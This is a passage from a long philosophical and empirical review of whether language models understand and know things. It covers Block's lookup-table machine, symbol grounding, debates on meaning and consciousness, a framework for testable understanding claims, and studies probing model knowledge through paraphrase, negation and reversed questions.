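Block attacked behavioural tests without denying that programs can be intelligent. He first defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, so that it would not depend on a judge who might be fooled. He then described a machine with this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every conversation short enough to type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

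Block thought that a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster" if its programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks brilliant because he copies each one's moves against the other. If Block is right, a test of understanding has to consider how a system produces its replies as well as how it behaves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published response, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its internal processes. That position requires the machine to behave differently from an intelligent person in some way, but Block designed his example so that it wouldn't.

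Nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and exchanges of only 100 words, there are 10,000 choices for each position, so the number of possible exchanges is:

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 10^320 exchanges. Most would be gibberish, but even if only one in 10^200 made sense, there would still be 10^200 to store. Block considered the same objection, using a figure of 10^1500 for an hour's conversation. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

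The size of the lookup table matters when testing a real system. A model with 500 billion two-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. That is too small to hold a separate reply for every conversation the model can handle sensibly, so it must compute replies by some method that also works on new inputs.

That method needn't amount to understanding. A model could still have memorised the answers to a particular exam, since a thousand questions and answers take up very little space. Block also suggested that a small table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might converse as well as most people. Even a general method might not satisfy him. He imagined a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body, and he thought it would be doing physics, not philosophy. He says his table lacks "richness" of processing,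 perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems. He admits that he can't say much more about what this richness is.

### Symbol grounding and the octopus

A model that computes its replies may still not know what its words stand for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and asked how symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who read them. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He proposed tying some words directly to the ability to recognise things by sight or another sense, and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can then recognise the first zebra they see.

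Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

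The bear is not a good test for a current model, which can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. But Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They could say that a model that gives excellent advice is still only producing forms, and answering them would then require an account of meaning.

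Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning is its role in relation to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. The approach works best for logical words. Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", has arguably grasped "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern, whether its two states stand for on and off or for nothing at all. The pattern concerns truth only if A and B already mean something. The difficulty is greater for a word like "bear", because knowing how it relates to "fur" and "forest" doesn't connect it to the animal.

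Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the connection between a model's words and the things they refer to comes from outside the model. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's adaptation of their main example, Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Lucy can refer to him without having met him or having any true beliefs about him, because she got his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words in the same way. Its training text consists of words that people have already used to talk about things, so the model's words refer to those things too.

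Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name "Peano" as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be minimal, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Even if they are right, referring to something takes much less than understanding it. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing nothing true about him, and a model could likewise refer to adrenal glands without grasping what they do.

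In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restated Harnad's problem for systems that compute with vectors, calling it the vector grounding problem. They distinguished five meanings of "grounding" and argued that the important one is reference. On their account, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and acquired the function of doing so through selection. Training on human feedback might supply that function if it favours states that help the model get facts right. They concluded that some language models can solve the problem, and that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it. But human feedback is an imperfect source of such functions because raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic)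 Language*.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate something.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It turns out to be a cricket bat. Most people would say that her statement was false, so what she meant by "bat" must have depended on her intention. A model has no such intention, they argue, so nothing settles whether its word "bat" refers to the animal or the cricket bat. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words, as they might if an ant happened to trace an English sentence in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye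 call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case rests partly on a claim about how models work, which researchers can check. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses, so its internal state can't determine which is meant. This is true of the input vector but not of the later hidden states, which attention changes to fit the rest of the sentence. Stone and Stojnić make the same point about "racket", whose vectors move apart in training depending on whether the nearby words concern tennis or noise. This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require a conscious plan and count a link from an internal representation to behaviour as an implicit intention. A state that distinguishes the two senses of "bat" and influences the next words looks quite close to an implicit intention, although they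 would say that it represents only statistics about tokens.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the third claim. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They assume that a system with such abilities also has beliefs, knowledge and intentions. When sceptics say that a model is just autocomplete, Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. They also deny that odd mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children often make them. Both replies are fair, but they only answer objections. The positive case depends on the observation that ChatGPT understood the question, which sceptics dispute, and Weizenbaum's secretary might have said the same of ELIZA. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever never explain what an intention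 to communicate would be in a system like ChatGPT.

Stone and Stojnić themselves reject the second claim. In their examples, a speaker who intends to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still said "bat", and a doctor who texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm" by mistake, instead of texting their child, has still sent a meaningful sentence. They think that words get their meaning from their history in a community and from the process that selects them, and that chatbots can meet both conditions without having minds. The examples don't fully support this conclusion, because the speaker and the doctor both intended to communicate something. They show that meaning can depart from a particular intention, but not that it can exist without any intentions.

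People can mark a model's answers without settling this dispute. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true if the words have their ordinary meaning, and a marker who thinks the model's words have only an imitation of meaning can still give the answer the same mark.

### Consciousness

Jefferson's objection assumed that thinking involves feeling, and Searle also connects understanding with consciousness. In the Chinese room, he is sure that he doesn't understand the symbols partly because reading them is nothing like reading English. But people still understand English while they are asleep, in the same way that they know 7 × 7 = 49 when they aren't thinking about it. Anyone who defends the link would have to say that understanding requires the capacity for conscious thought, not conscious thought at every moment.

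Others reject the link between understanding and consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that they can allow a program to produce understanding without consciousness, and a robot to be conscious without understanding language. For functionalists, consciousness matters to understanding only if it plays a part in what understanding does. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their defence of machine minds, which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes as neutral on the issue.

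If understanding requires consciousness, anyone who says whether a model understands must take a side on machine consciousness, about which experts disagree widely. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 percent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. A doctor who asks whether a model understands Addison's disease mostly wants to know how it will handle the next patient. For that purpose, whether the model feels anything matters only if feeling would change its answers.

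### Objections that no test could answer

Researchers can test whether a model's hidden states distinguish two meanings of "bat", but no finding about its program would satisfy Searle, because he would deny understanding even to a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain. On his view, inspecting a machine's program can only count against it. He says he would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. A discovery about the machine's physical causal powers could in principle change his mind, but he gives no test for them. He attributes minds to dogs and apes because of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to humans. His objection applies equally to a model that diagnoses every patient correctly and to one that guesses, so it can't help a doctor choose between them.

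An argument by Hattiangadi and Schoubye puts meaning equally out of reach. Imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but completely different meanings, and which produces exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so examining the two models could not reveal any difference in meaning. Such a community is hard to imagine in detail. If "rain" meant sunshine there, people would write that sunshine fills the rivers, unless "fills" and "rivers" had also changed their meanings to match. But the argument needs only one consistent way of changing all the meanings.

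If understanding requires conscious feeling, tests that establish only what a system does and how it does it can't verify understanding either. Turing replied to Jefferson that people face the same difficulty with each other and politely assume that everyone thinks. That is a reason not to demand certainty about machines, but it doesn't establish which machines deserve the same assumption.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a speaker is committed to a claim only if others can challenge it, penalise the speaker for it and withdraw the speaker's right to make it. This standing depends on the speaker's position among other people, so he says that no behavioural evidence could establish it, however capable the model. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. Finding out whether they had would require studying the institutions,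 because testing the model wouldn't settle it.

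## Turning a claim of understanding into something testable

A doctor who says that a model understands Addison's disease usually means something that further patients could show to be wrong. But the sentence "the AI understands Addison's disease" doesn't specify which patients those would be, or whether the claim concerns the model's answers or whatever produces them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and give five steps for turning such a sentence into a claim that evidence can support or refute:

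1. Name the system. It could be an architecture (language models in general), one trained model with fixed weights, a trained model with tools such as web search, or a model together with the people who use it.
2. Name the target, since a system can understand one part of a subject and not another.
3. Choose an account of understanding, and add any requirement about the system's history or experience.
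4. Compare the claim with the evidence, and narrow the claim if the evidence doesn't cover it.
5. Answer the question.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. On a model-based account, it consists in what the system has inside, such as a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects the system's behaviour. The two accounts can be combined, and either can include further requirements. One such requirement is a history that connects the system to the target in the right way. For example, an image classifier may sort certain pictures into "class 949", and this is a class of strawberries partly because people used the label for pictures of strawberries. Another is experience, which is most plausible as a requirement for targets such as love or grief.

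The doctor's claim might become: "This version of the model, without web search, can tell adrenal gland failure from pituitary failure in adults, including patients unlike any published case, and it changes its diagnosis when a change in potassium or skin colour calls for it." This ability-based claim doesn't require the model to have any particular history or experience, and new cases could refute it. A model-based version would add that the model represents what the glands are doing and uses that representation to reach the diagnosis. Correct diagnoses could support that claim but not establish it by themselves.

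The answer can depend on which system is tested. A model that is unreliable alone may be part of a reliable system if a doctor corrects its mistakes. Some products send different questions to different models without telling the user, so an outside tester should make the claim about the product rather than any one model.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues show why the choice of account matters with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION calculates

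d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 percent.

The following invented figures for a falling baseball show how a table can score higher than a law of physics. An answer counts as right if it is within 3 percent of the actual distance.

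| Time | Actual distance | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 10.8 m | no entry | 11.0 m |
| 3 seconds | 40.6 m | 40.6 m | 44.1 m |

At three seconds, EQUATION is wrong because the air has slowed the ball, while LOOK-UP is right because someone measured that fall. However, LOOK-UP has no answer for a fall of 1.5 seconds.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on the facts about both programs. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence, and chooses EQUATION because of its internal structure. Repeating the test won't settle their dispute, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

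A model-based account favours Dr Decode. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, in which doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP contains it at best implicitly, spread over its entries. This difference would remain even if the two programs answered every test question identically.

Whether an ability-based account favours Dr Benchmark depends on which performance counts. Suppose that LOOK-UP is right whenever its table contains the time and wrong otherwise, while EQUATION is right 76 percent of the time on both old and new times. LOOK-UP's score is then the share of questions its table covers. It wins when that share is 83 percent, but if half the times are new, it loses by 50 percent to 76. Chen and colleagues therefore think that EQUATION can have understanding that LOOK-UP lacks on an ability-based account, if performance on new cases counts.

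But new cases don't always distinguish the programs. A table with an entry for every tenth of a second could estimate the times in between by averaging the two nearest entries, and nearly all of its estimates would be right. A tester would have to ask about times beyond the last entry, or about a fall on the Moon, to detect the table.

Adding a requirement about history complicates the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it is directly connected to particular falling objects, including the effects of air. Chen and colleagues say this might justify crediting it with some understanding of those falls, but not of gravity. They don't specify where EQUATION came from, although they consider its formula good evidence that measurements shaped it somehow. A requirement about experience doesn't separate the two programs, since presumably neither feels anything.

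### When a score is only evidence

If understanding is an ability, a system that has the ability understands. But a test covers only some of the occasions on which the system could use that ability, so a score is only evidence that the system has it. If understanding is something internal, a score is less direct evidence, because the tester also has to infer the internal cause from the behaviour.

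A test score that is good evidence of understanding in a person may not be good evidence of it in a machine. A high score on the American bar exam suggests that a law graduate understands the law, partly because people who do well can usually handle cases unlike those in the exam. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that its score may not reflect the same ability to generalise, and doesn't reflect any experience of legal practice. A score is also weaker evidence when developers have trained a system to do well on that test.

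Internal evidence also has a weakness. If a scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying it, many people would hesitate to say that the person understood the law. This is a good reason to combine the two accounts by requiring an internal model that the system uses.

### What philosophers add

Chen and colleagues don't say which abilities or internal properties amount to understanding. Philosophers have proposed several, and most of the proposals suggest a test.

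James Woodward emphasises the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a mechanic who understands engines and can anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. EQUATION can do something similar if g is a separate quantity in the program, because someone can then replace 9.8 with the Moon's 1.6 and get 7.2 metres for a three-second fall. A version that stored only the product of 0.5 and 9.8 would give the same answers on Earth, but it would have no separate value of g to change for the Moon. Neither version could predict how a feather falls through air.

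Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is true requires what she calls cognitive control over the relation between a fact and the reasons for it. Someone might accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because people owe help to the very needy, but have little idea how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, they must be able to use that relation, for example by drawing further conclusions from it. A checker could ask a model to explain a diagnosis in its own words, then change the reason for the diagnosis and see whether the model draws a different conclusion.

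These abilities don't always occur together in models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then paired "out" with "soft" when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly said that these words don't rhyme. A claim that GPT-4o understood the rhyme scheme would have to specify whether that meant explaining it, using it or spotting mistakes.

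Kareem Khalifa thinks understanding needs no special theory, because understanding why something happened is just knowing a correct explanation of it. If so, the tests for knowledge would be enough. Bradford Skow objects that someone who has no idea how acid turns litmus paper red can know that the paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, and still not understand why it did. Others reply that such a person understands a little, just as people who don't know the chemistry understand why their eyes water when they chop onions.

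On this reply, understanding comes in degrees, and there may be more than one scale. *Explicating objectual understanding* measures it by how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified they are in relying on it. A single overall score would hide the difference between a model that uses a false theory skilfully and one that states a true theory but can't apply it.

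Other philosophers connect understanding with unification or compression, which means covering many cases with few principles. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. A table with an entry for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds has 1,000 entries. EQUATION replaces them with one constant and one rule. On this view, a system that only memorises has no understanding, and most systems fall somewhere between memorising and having a compact, general model. Freeborn thinks neural networks often have "fractured" understanding, made up of pieces that each work locally, with few general principles to unite them.

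Compression is useful evidence of understanding only if the checker has specified the target, meaning what the system is supposed to understand. The rule "Tiredness with dark skin means Addison's disease" is short and may predict exam answers very well, but it mainly describes a pattern in exams. Freeborn's account therefore also requires a stable connection between the internal model and its target. He warns that debates about language models often conflate two targets, human language and the world people use it to describe.

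Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding must be true. EQUATION is strictly false of every fall through air, so if we demanded complete accuracy, we would have to deny that it captures anything about falling baseballs. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, considers that demand too restrictive, because scientists understand the world partly through simplified models that they know to be false. Michael Strevens argues that a good simplification leaves out only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. Air makes almost no difference to how a baseball falls off a table, but it makes a large difference to how a feather falls. A checker can therefore accept an AI model's simplifications and test whether the model recognises when they fail.

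Understanding why an event happened allows less falsehood about the event itself. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, points out that nobody can understand why Jesse James robbed a bank if he didn't rob it. A model that fluently explains an event that never happened doesn't understand why it happened.

The requirement about history depends partly on whether understanding can arise by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth. He thinks the reader could understand the period, as long as the facts fit together in the reader's mind. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can rule out understanding just as it rules out knowledge. A checker who agrees with Grimm has to investigate where a model's accurate picture came from, even if the model passes every other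 test.

### Whether the question is worth asking

Understanding has so many definitions that the dispute can seem to be only about words. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that whether chatbots truly understand language depends on the criteria one adopts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. A doctor might reasonably want to know only which tasks those are.

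Queloz and Beckmann reply that anyone who has to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones will bring the concept of understanding back under another name. They imagine a doctor who gets an intriguing diagnosis from a model in a puzzling case. A mathematical description of the model won't help, because it applies equally to good diagnoses and ludicrous ones. Calling the model a pattern matcher won't help until the doctor can say which kind of pattern matching deserves trust. A model can score 95 percent on a benchmark by using shortcuts that would fail on this patient. The model's record on similar cases would be more useful, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify.

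So the doctor has to ask about the process that produced the answer. Does the diagnosis depend on the factors that affect the disease? Does the model still succeed on reworded or new cases? Are its statements about symptoms, complications and treatment consistent with each other? Has it found an underlying rule? Queloz and Beckmann point out that philosophers already use these questions to define understanding. They conclude that someone who asks these questions but avoids the word "understanding" has effectively conceded the debate.

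The step about similar cases is too quick. Suppose a hospital followed up the last 500 puzzling cases in which its doctors consulted the model, and found that 450 of the diagnoses were right. If the next patient comes from the same stream of cases, the doctor has reason to expect about 90 percent reliability without knowing which disease is involved. That figure can't show whether the diagnosis is wrong for this patient, but the model's stated confidence might help if the hospital's records showed that its confident answers were right more often. Using confidence this way wouldn't require any concept of understanding.

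The doctor can sometimes test the model without looking inside it. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann cite, GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it relied partly on the actors' names, and swapping them often reversed the classification. Anyone could run that test from outside, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that such tests provide some evidence, though not proof. The example also supports them in one respect, because a tester would need some idea of what a judgement about a review should depend on to think of swapping the names. Having such an idea is close to what Woodward means by understanding.

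It is less clear that the concept that returns is understanding. A pocket calculator correctly answers sums nobody has entered before, and people trust it because its circuits follow the rules of arithmetic. It would do well on most of the doctor's questions within its narrow subject, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. Searle could accept that some programs follow the structure of a disease and others don't, and still deny that any of them understands it. The argument works better against people who dismiss all outputs as equally mindless and think no further distinction is needed.

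Hannon offers another way to distinguish knowledge from understanding. He follows Edward Craig, who holds that people speak of knowing to pick out good sources of information, and proposes that they speak of understanding to pick out people with good explanations. A doctor who only wants the right diagnosis needs a good source, so the relevant concept may be knowledge. The doctor needs an explanation when the treatment fails or when the next patient differs in some important way.

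Queloz and Beckmann are right that the distinctions matter to people who rely on models, but their argument doesn't show that everyone must call the favoured side of each distinction "understanding". A sceptic and an enthusiast could both test the rewritten claim about adrenal failure, agree on the result, and still disagree about whether to use the word.

### Who gets the credit

A model that passed every such test would still have learned about adrenal failure from people who had worked it out. *Deflating Deflationism* describes a kind of sceptical argument on which a model's training history already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to explain it by any capacity of the model's own. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard raises a similar issue about people. He argues that when someone learns a truth simply by being told it, the speaker often deserves more of the credit than the listener.

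Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes credit for using a map from credit for being able to make one. Someone who can't make a map may still use one to find a route that the mapmaker never considered. Finding that route is the user's achievement, wherever the map came from, but it doesn't show that the user could survey unfamiliar country.

To show how independent these abilities can be, Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give the same answers to every question about which places are connected and which route is shortest. Both then receive reports stating which of the 15 possible connections exist among six places in a new area. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original map, however difficult, could have revealed this difference. Wu presents the case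 as a possibility and does not claim that real models fail this way.

Learning also depends on whether the system is given a rule or examples. A system may apply a new rule perfectly when someone states it, but fail to work it out from labelled examples. Wu therefore asks for separate evidence that a system can recognise things, apply what it has, learn from descriptions, learn from examples, and retain what it has learned. One well-known small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs and developed a general procedure that also worked on others. Wu credits the trained network with applying that procedure to new pairs, but not with being able to work out a different operation from a few examples. The fact that the network developed the procedure is evidence about the network together with its training process,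 which is a different system from the finished network with fixed weights.

Some philosophers doubt that people can pass on understanding the way they pass on the time of a train. A teacher can explain how type 2 diabetes works and the students may still not grasp it. If those philosophers are right, a model that understands a disease can't simply have received that understanding from its training texts. Training must have turned the texts into an ability. Others think explanations do pass on understanding to a listener with the right background. On either view, learning from other people doesn't rule out understanding, and most doctors learned about Addison's disease from teachers and textbooks. Their success with it doesn't show that they could have identified the disease before anyone had described it. To test whether a model could identify an undescribed disease, a checker would have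 to give it patient records for a condition that its training texts don't mention.

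## Testing knowledge with questions

In most tests of what a model knows, a checker asks a question, compares the answer with a key, and counts the model as knowing the fact if the two match. The checker can make the test stricter by rewording, negating or reversing the question, and by asking about facts that follow from the answer. Models often fail these further questions about facts they seemed to know, but such failures don't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

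### One question

In an early standard test, models had to fill in a blank. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts from sources such as the public database Wikidata into sentences with one missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words and passed if it put the right one first. BERT-large, a 2018 model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, passed for 32.3 percent of the Wikidata facts. It did best on one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", where it passed for 74.5 percent.

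A right answer may reflect only an association between words, as Petroni and colleagues acknowledged. It may also be a guess, since a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22 percent on the same Wikidata facts.

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact, because a differently worded prompt might have produced the right answer. Petroni and colleagues therefore called their scores a lower bound on what the models know. The scores are a lower bound only if every right answer counts as knowledge, because models can answer correctly through lucky associations. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank tests can also underestimate what models trained to predict the next word can recall.

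### Several wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models give the same answer when a statement is reworded, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 types of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both be completed with the same television channel. BERT-large gave matching answers for only 61.1 percent of such pairs, even though it could choose only from plausible answers. It completed 48.1 percent of the facts correctly in their original wording, but only 29.5 percent correctly in every wording. Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a program that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate.

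Newer models still have this problem. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on paraphrased questions that they had checked for changes in meaning. They turned off random sampling so that any change in a model's answer had to come from the change in wording. These are some of their results, in percent correct.

| Model and subject | Original wording | At least one wording | Every wording |
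|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, obscure facts | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0 | 96.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, common misconceptions | 65.2 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| The same, with reasoning tokens | 81.8 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4 percent over all wordings of the obscure questions, almost the same as its score on the original wording, because individual answers changed in both directions and the changes cancelled out. This may be why *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 13 models, since it compared overall scores for two styles of question.

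If a model correctly answers at least one wording of a question, Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that it has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. That is sometimes true, but several wordings also give a model several chances to guess. The researchers also found that most models gave more correct answers when the models paraphrased the question first. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so the main effect of paraphrasing was that it declined to answer less often.

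Requiring success on every wording has the opposite fault, because one slip counts as ignorance. If a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each of ten wordings correctly, and the slips are independent, it gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). Calderon and colleagues reduce this problem by asking each question eight times and requiring more than half of the gradable answers to be right. The same model would then pass all ten wordings more than 99 percent of the time. A model that is reliably misled by one wording would still fail, and a checker wants to find that kind of failure.

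### Negation

Someone who knows that birds can fly should not also say that they can't. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added words such as "not" to the sentences of Petroni and colleagues. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". A stray word before the sentence could also mislead the model, which completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk".

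These failures are hard to interpret because BERT had to put some word in the gap, and a sentence such as "He was not born in the city of ___" has thousands of correct completions. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model on invented facts and then fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false. It labelled every new sentence correctly, including negated ones. This suggests that the model could learn to handle negation, even though it hadn't learned to do so from filling in gaps.

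Current models still make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

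The more confident the models were of their original answer, the more often they repeated it when "not" was added to the question. Answering "Madrid" to both versions is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know Spain's capital, and better evidence that it handles "not" badly. Even that is uncertain for some questions, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model that treated "not" as a typing error would also answer "Madrid".

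A checker can test negation without asking an odd question by asking whether the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the checker needs many facts or several versions of each question. The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under simple negation. A hospital that tells a model what not to prescribe would want to test how it handles negation, even if the model knows every drug.

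### The reversed question

Anyone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can normally say which country has Berlin as its capital. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can do the same. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest version was right 96.7 percent of the time when asked for the name from the description, but 0.1 percent of the time when asked for the description from the name. In a second set of facts, the name came first in training. When the model was then given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

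The models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they didn't lack the logical ability, but they could recall a fact learned in training in only one direction. Something similar seemed to happen with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 percent of the time. Given those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. Developers may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal personal information, but Llama-1 models without such training had the same difficulty.

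A model trained on a fact in one direction can still fail when asked about it in reverse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a model fine-tuned on who was whose husband scored zero on the reverse question. Adding specially designed training sentences raised the score to nearly 50 percent. Even a model that answers in both directions may have stored the fact separately for each. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined two training methods that reduce the problem and found signs of this separate storage.

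For large commercial models, the gap is now much smaller. Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and called a fact "encoded" if the model could supply it in its original context, such as the passage it came from. Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

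On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it. The models may instead be using only the direction they already know. If a question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and lists Tom Cruise as an option, the model can check who Tom Cruise's mother is. Reasoning might help in the same way, if the model suggests names and checks each one. Neither result shows that the model can get from the mother to the son directly.

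The checker also needs to make sure the reversed question is fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a fact doesn't always give a valid reversal. A model that has learned that Dante was a poet hasn't failed if it names Homer when asked for a poet.

### Facts that follow from the first

The strictest version also tests whether the model knows what follows from a fact. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. Requiring this seems too strict, because a player can live outside his team's city. Research on editing facts in models, which they also discuss, provides a better example. If someone edits a model to say that Messi plays for a different team, its answer about which league he plays in should change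 too.

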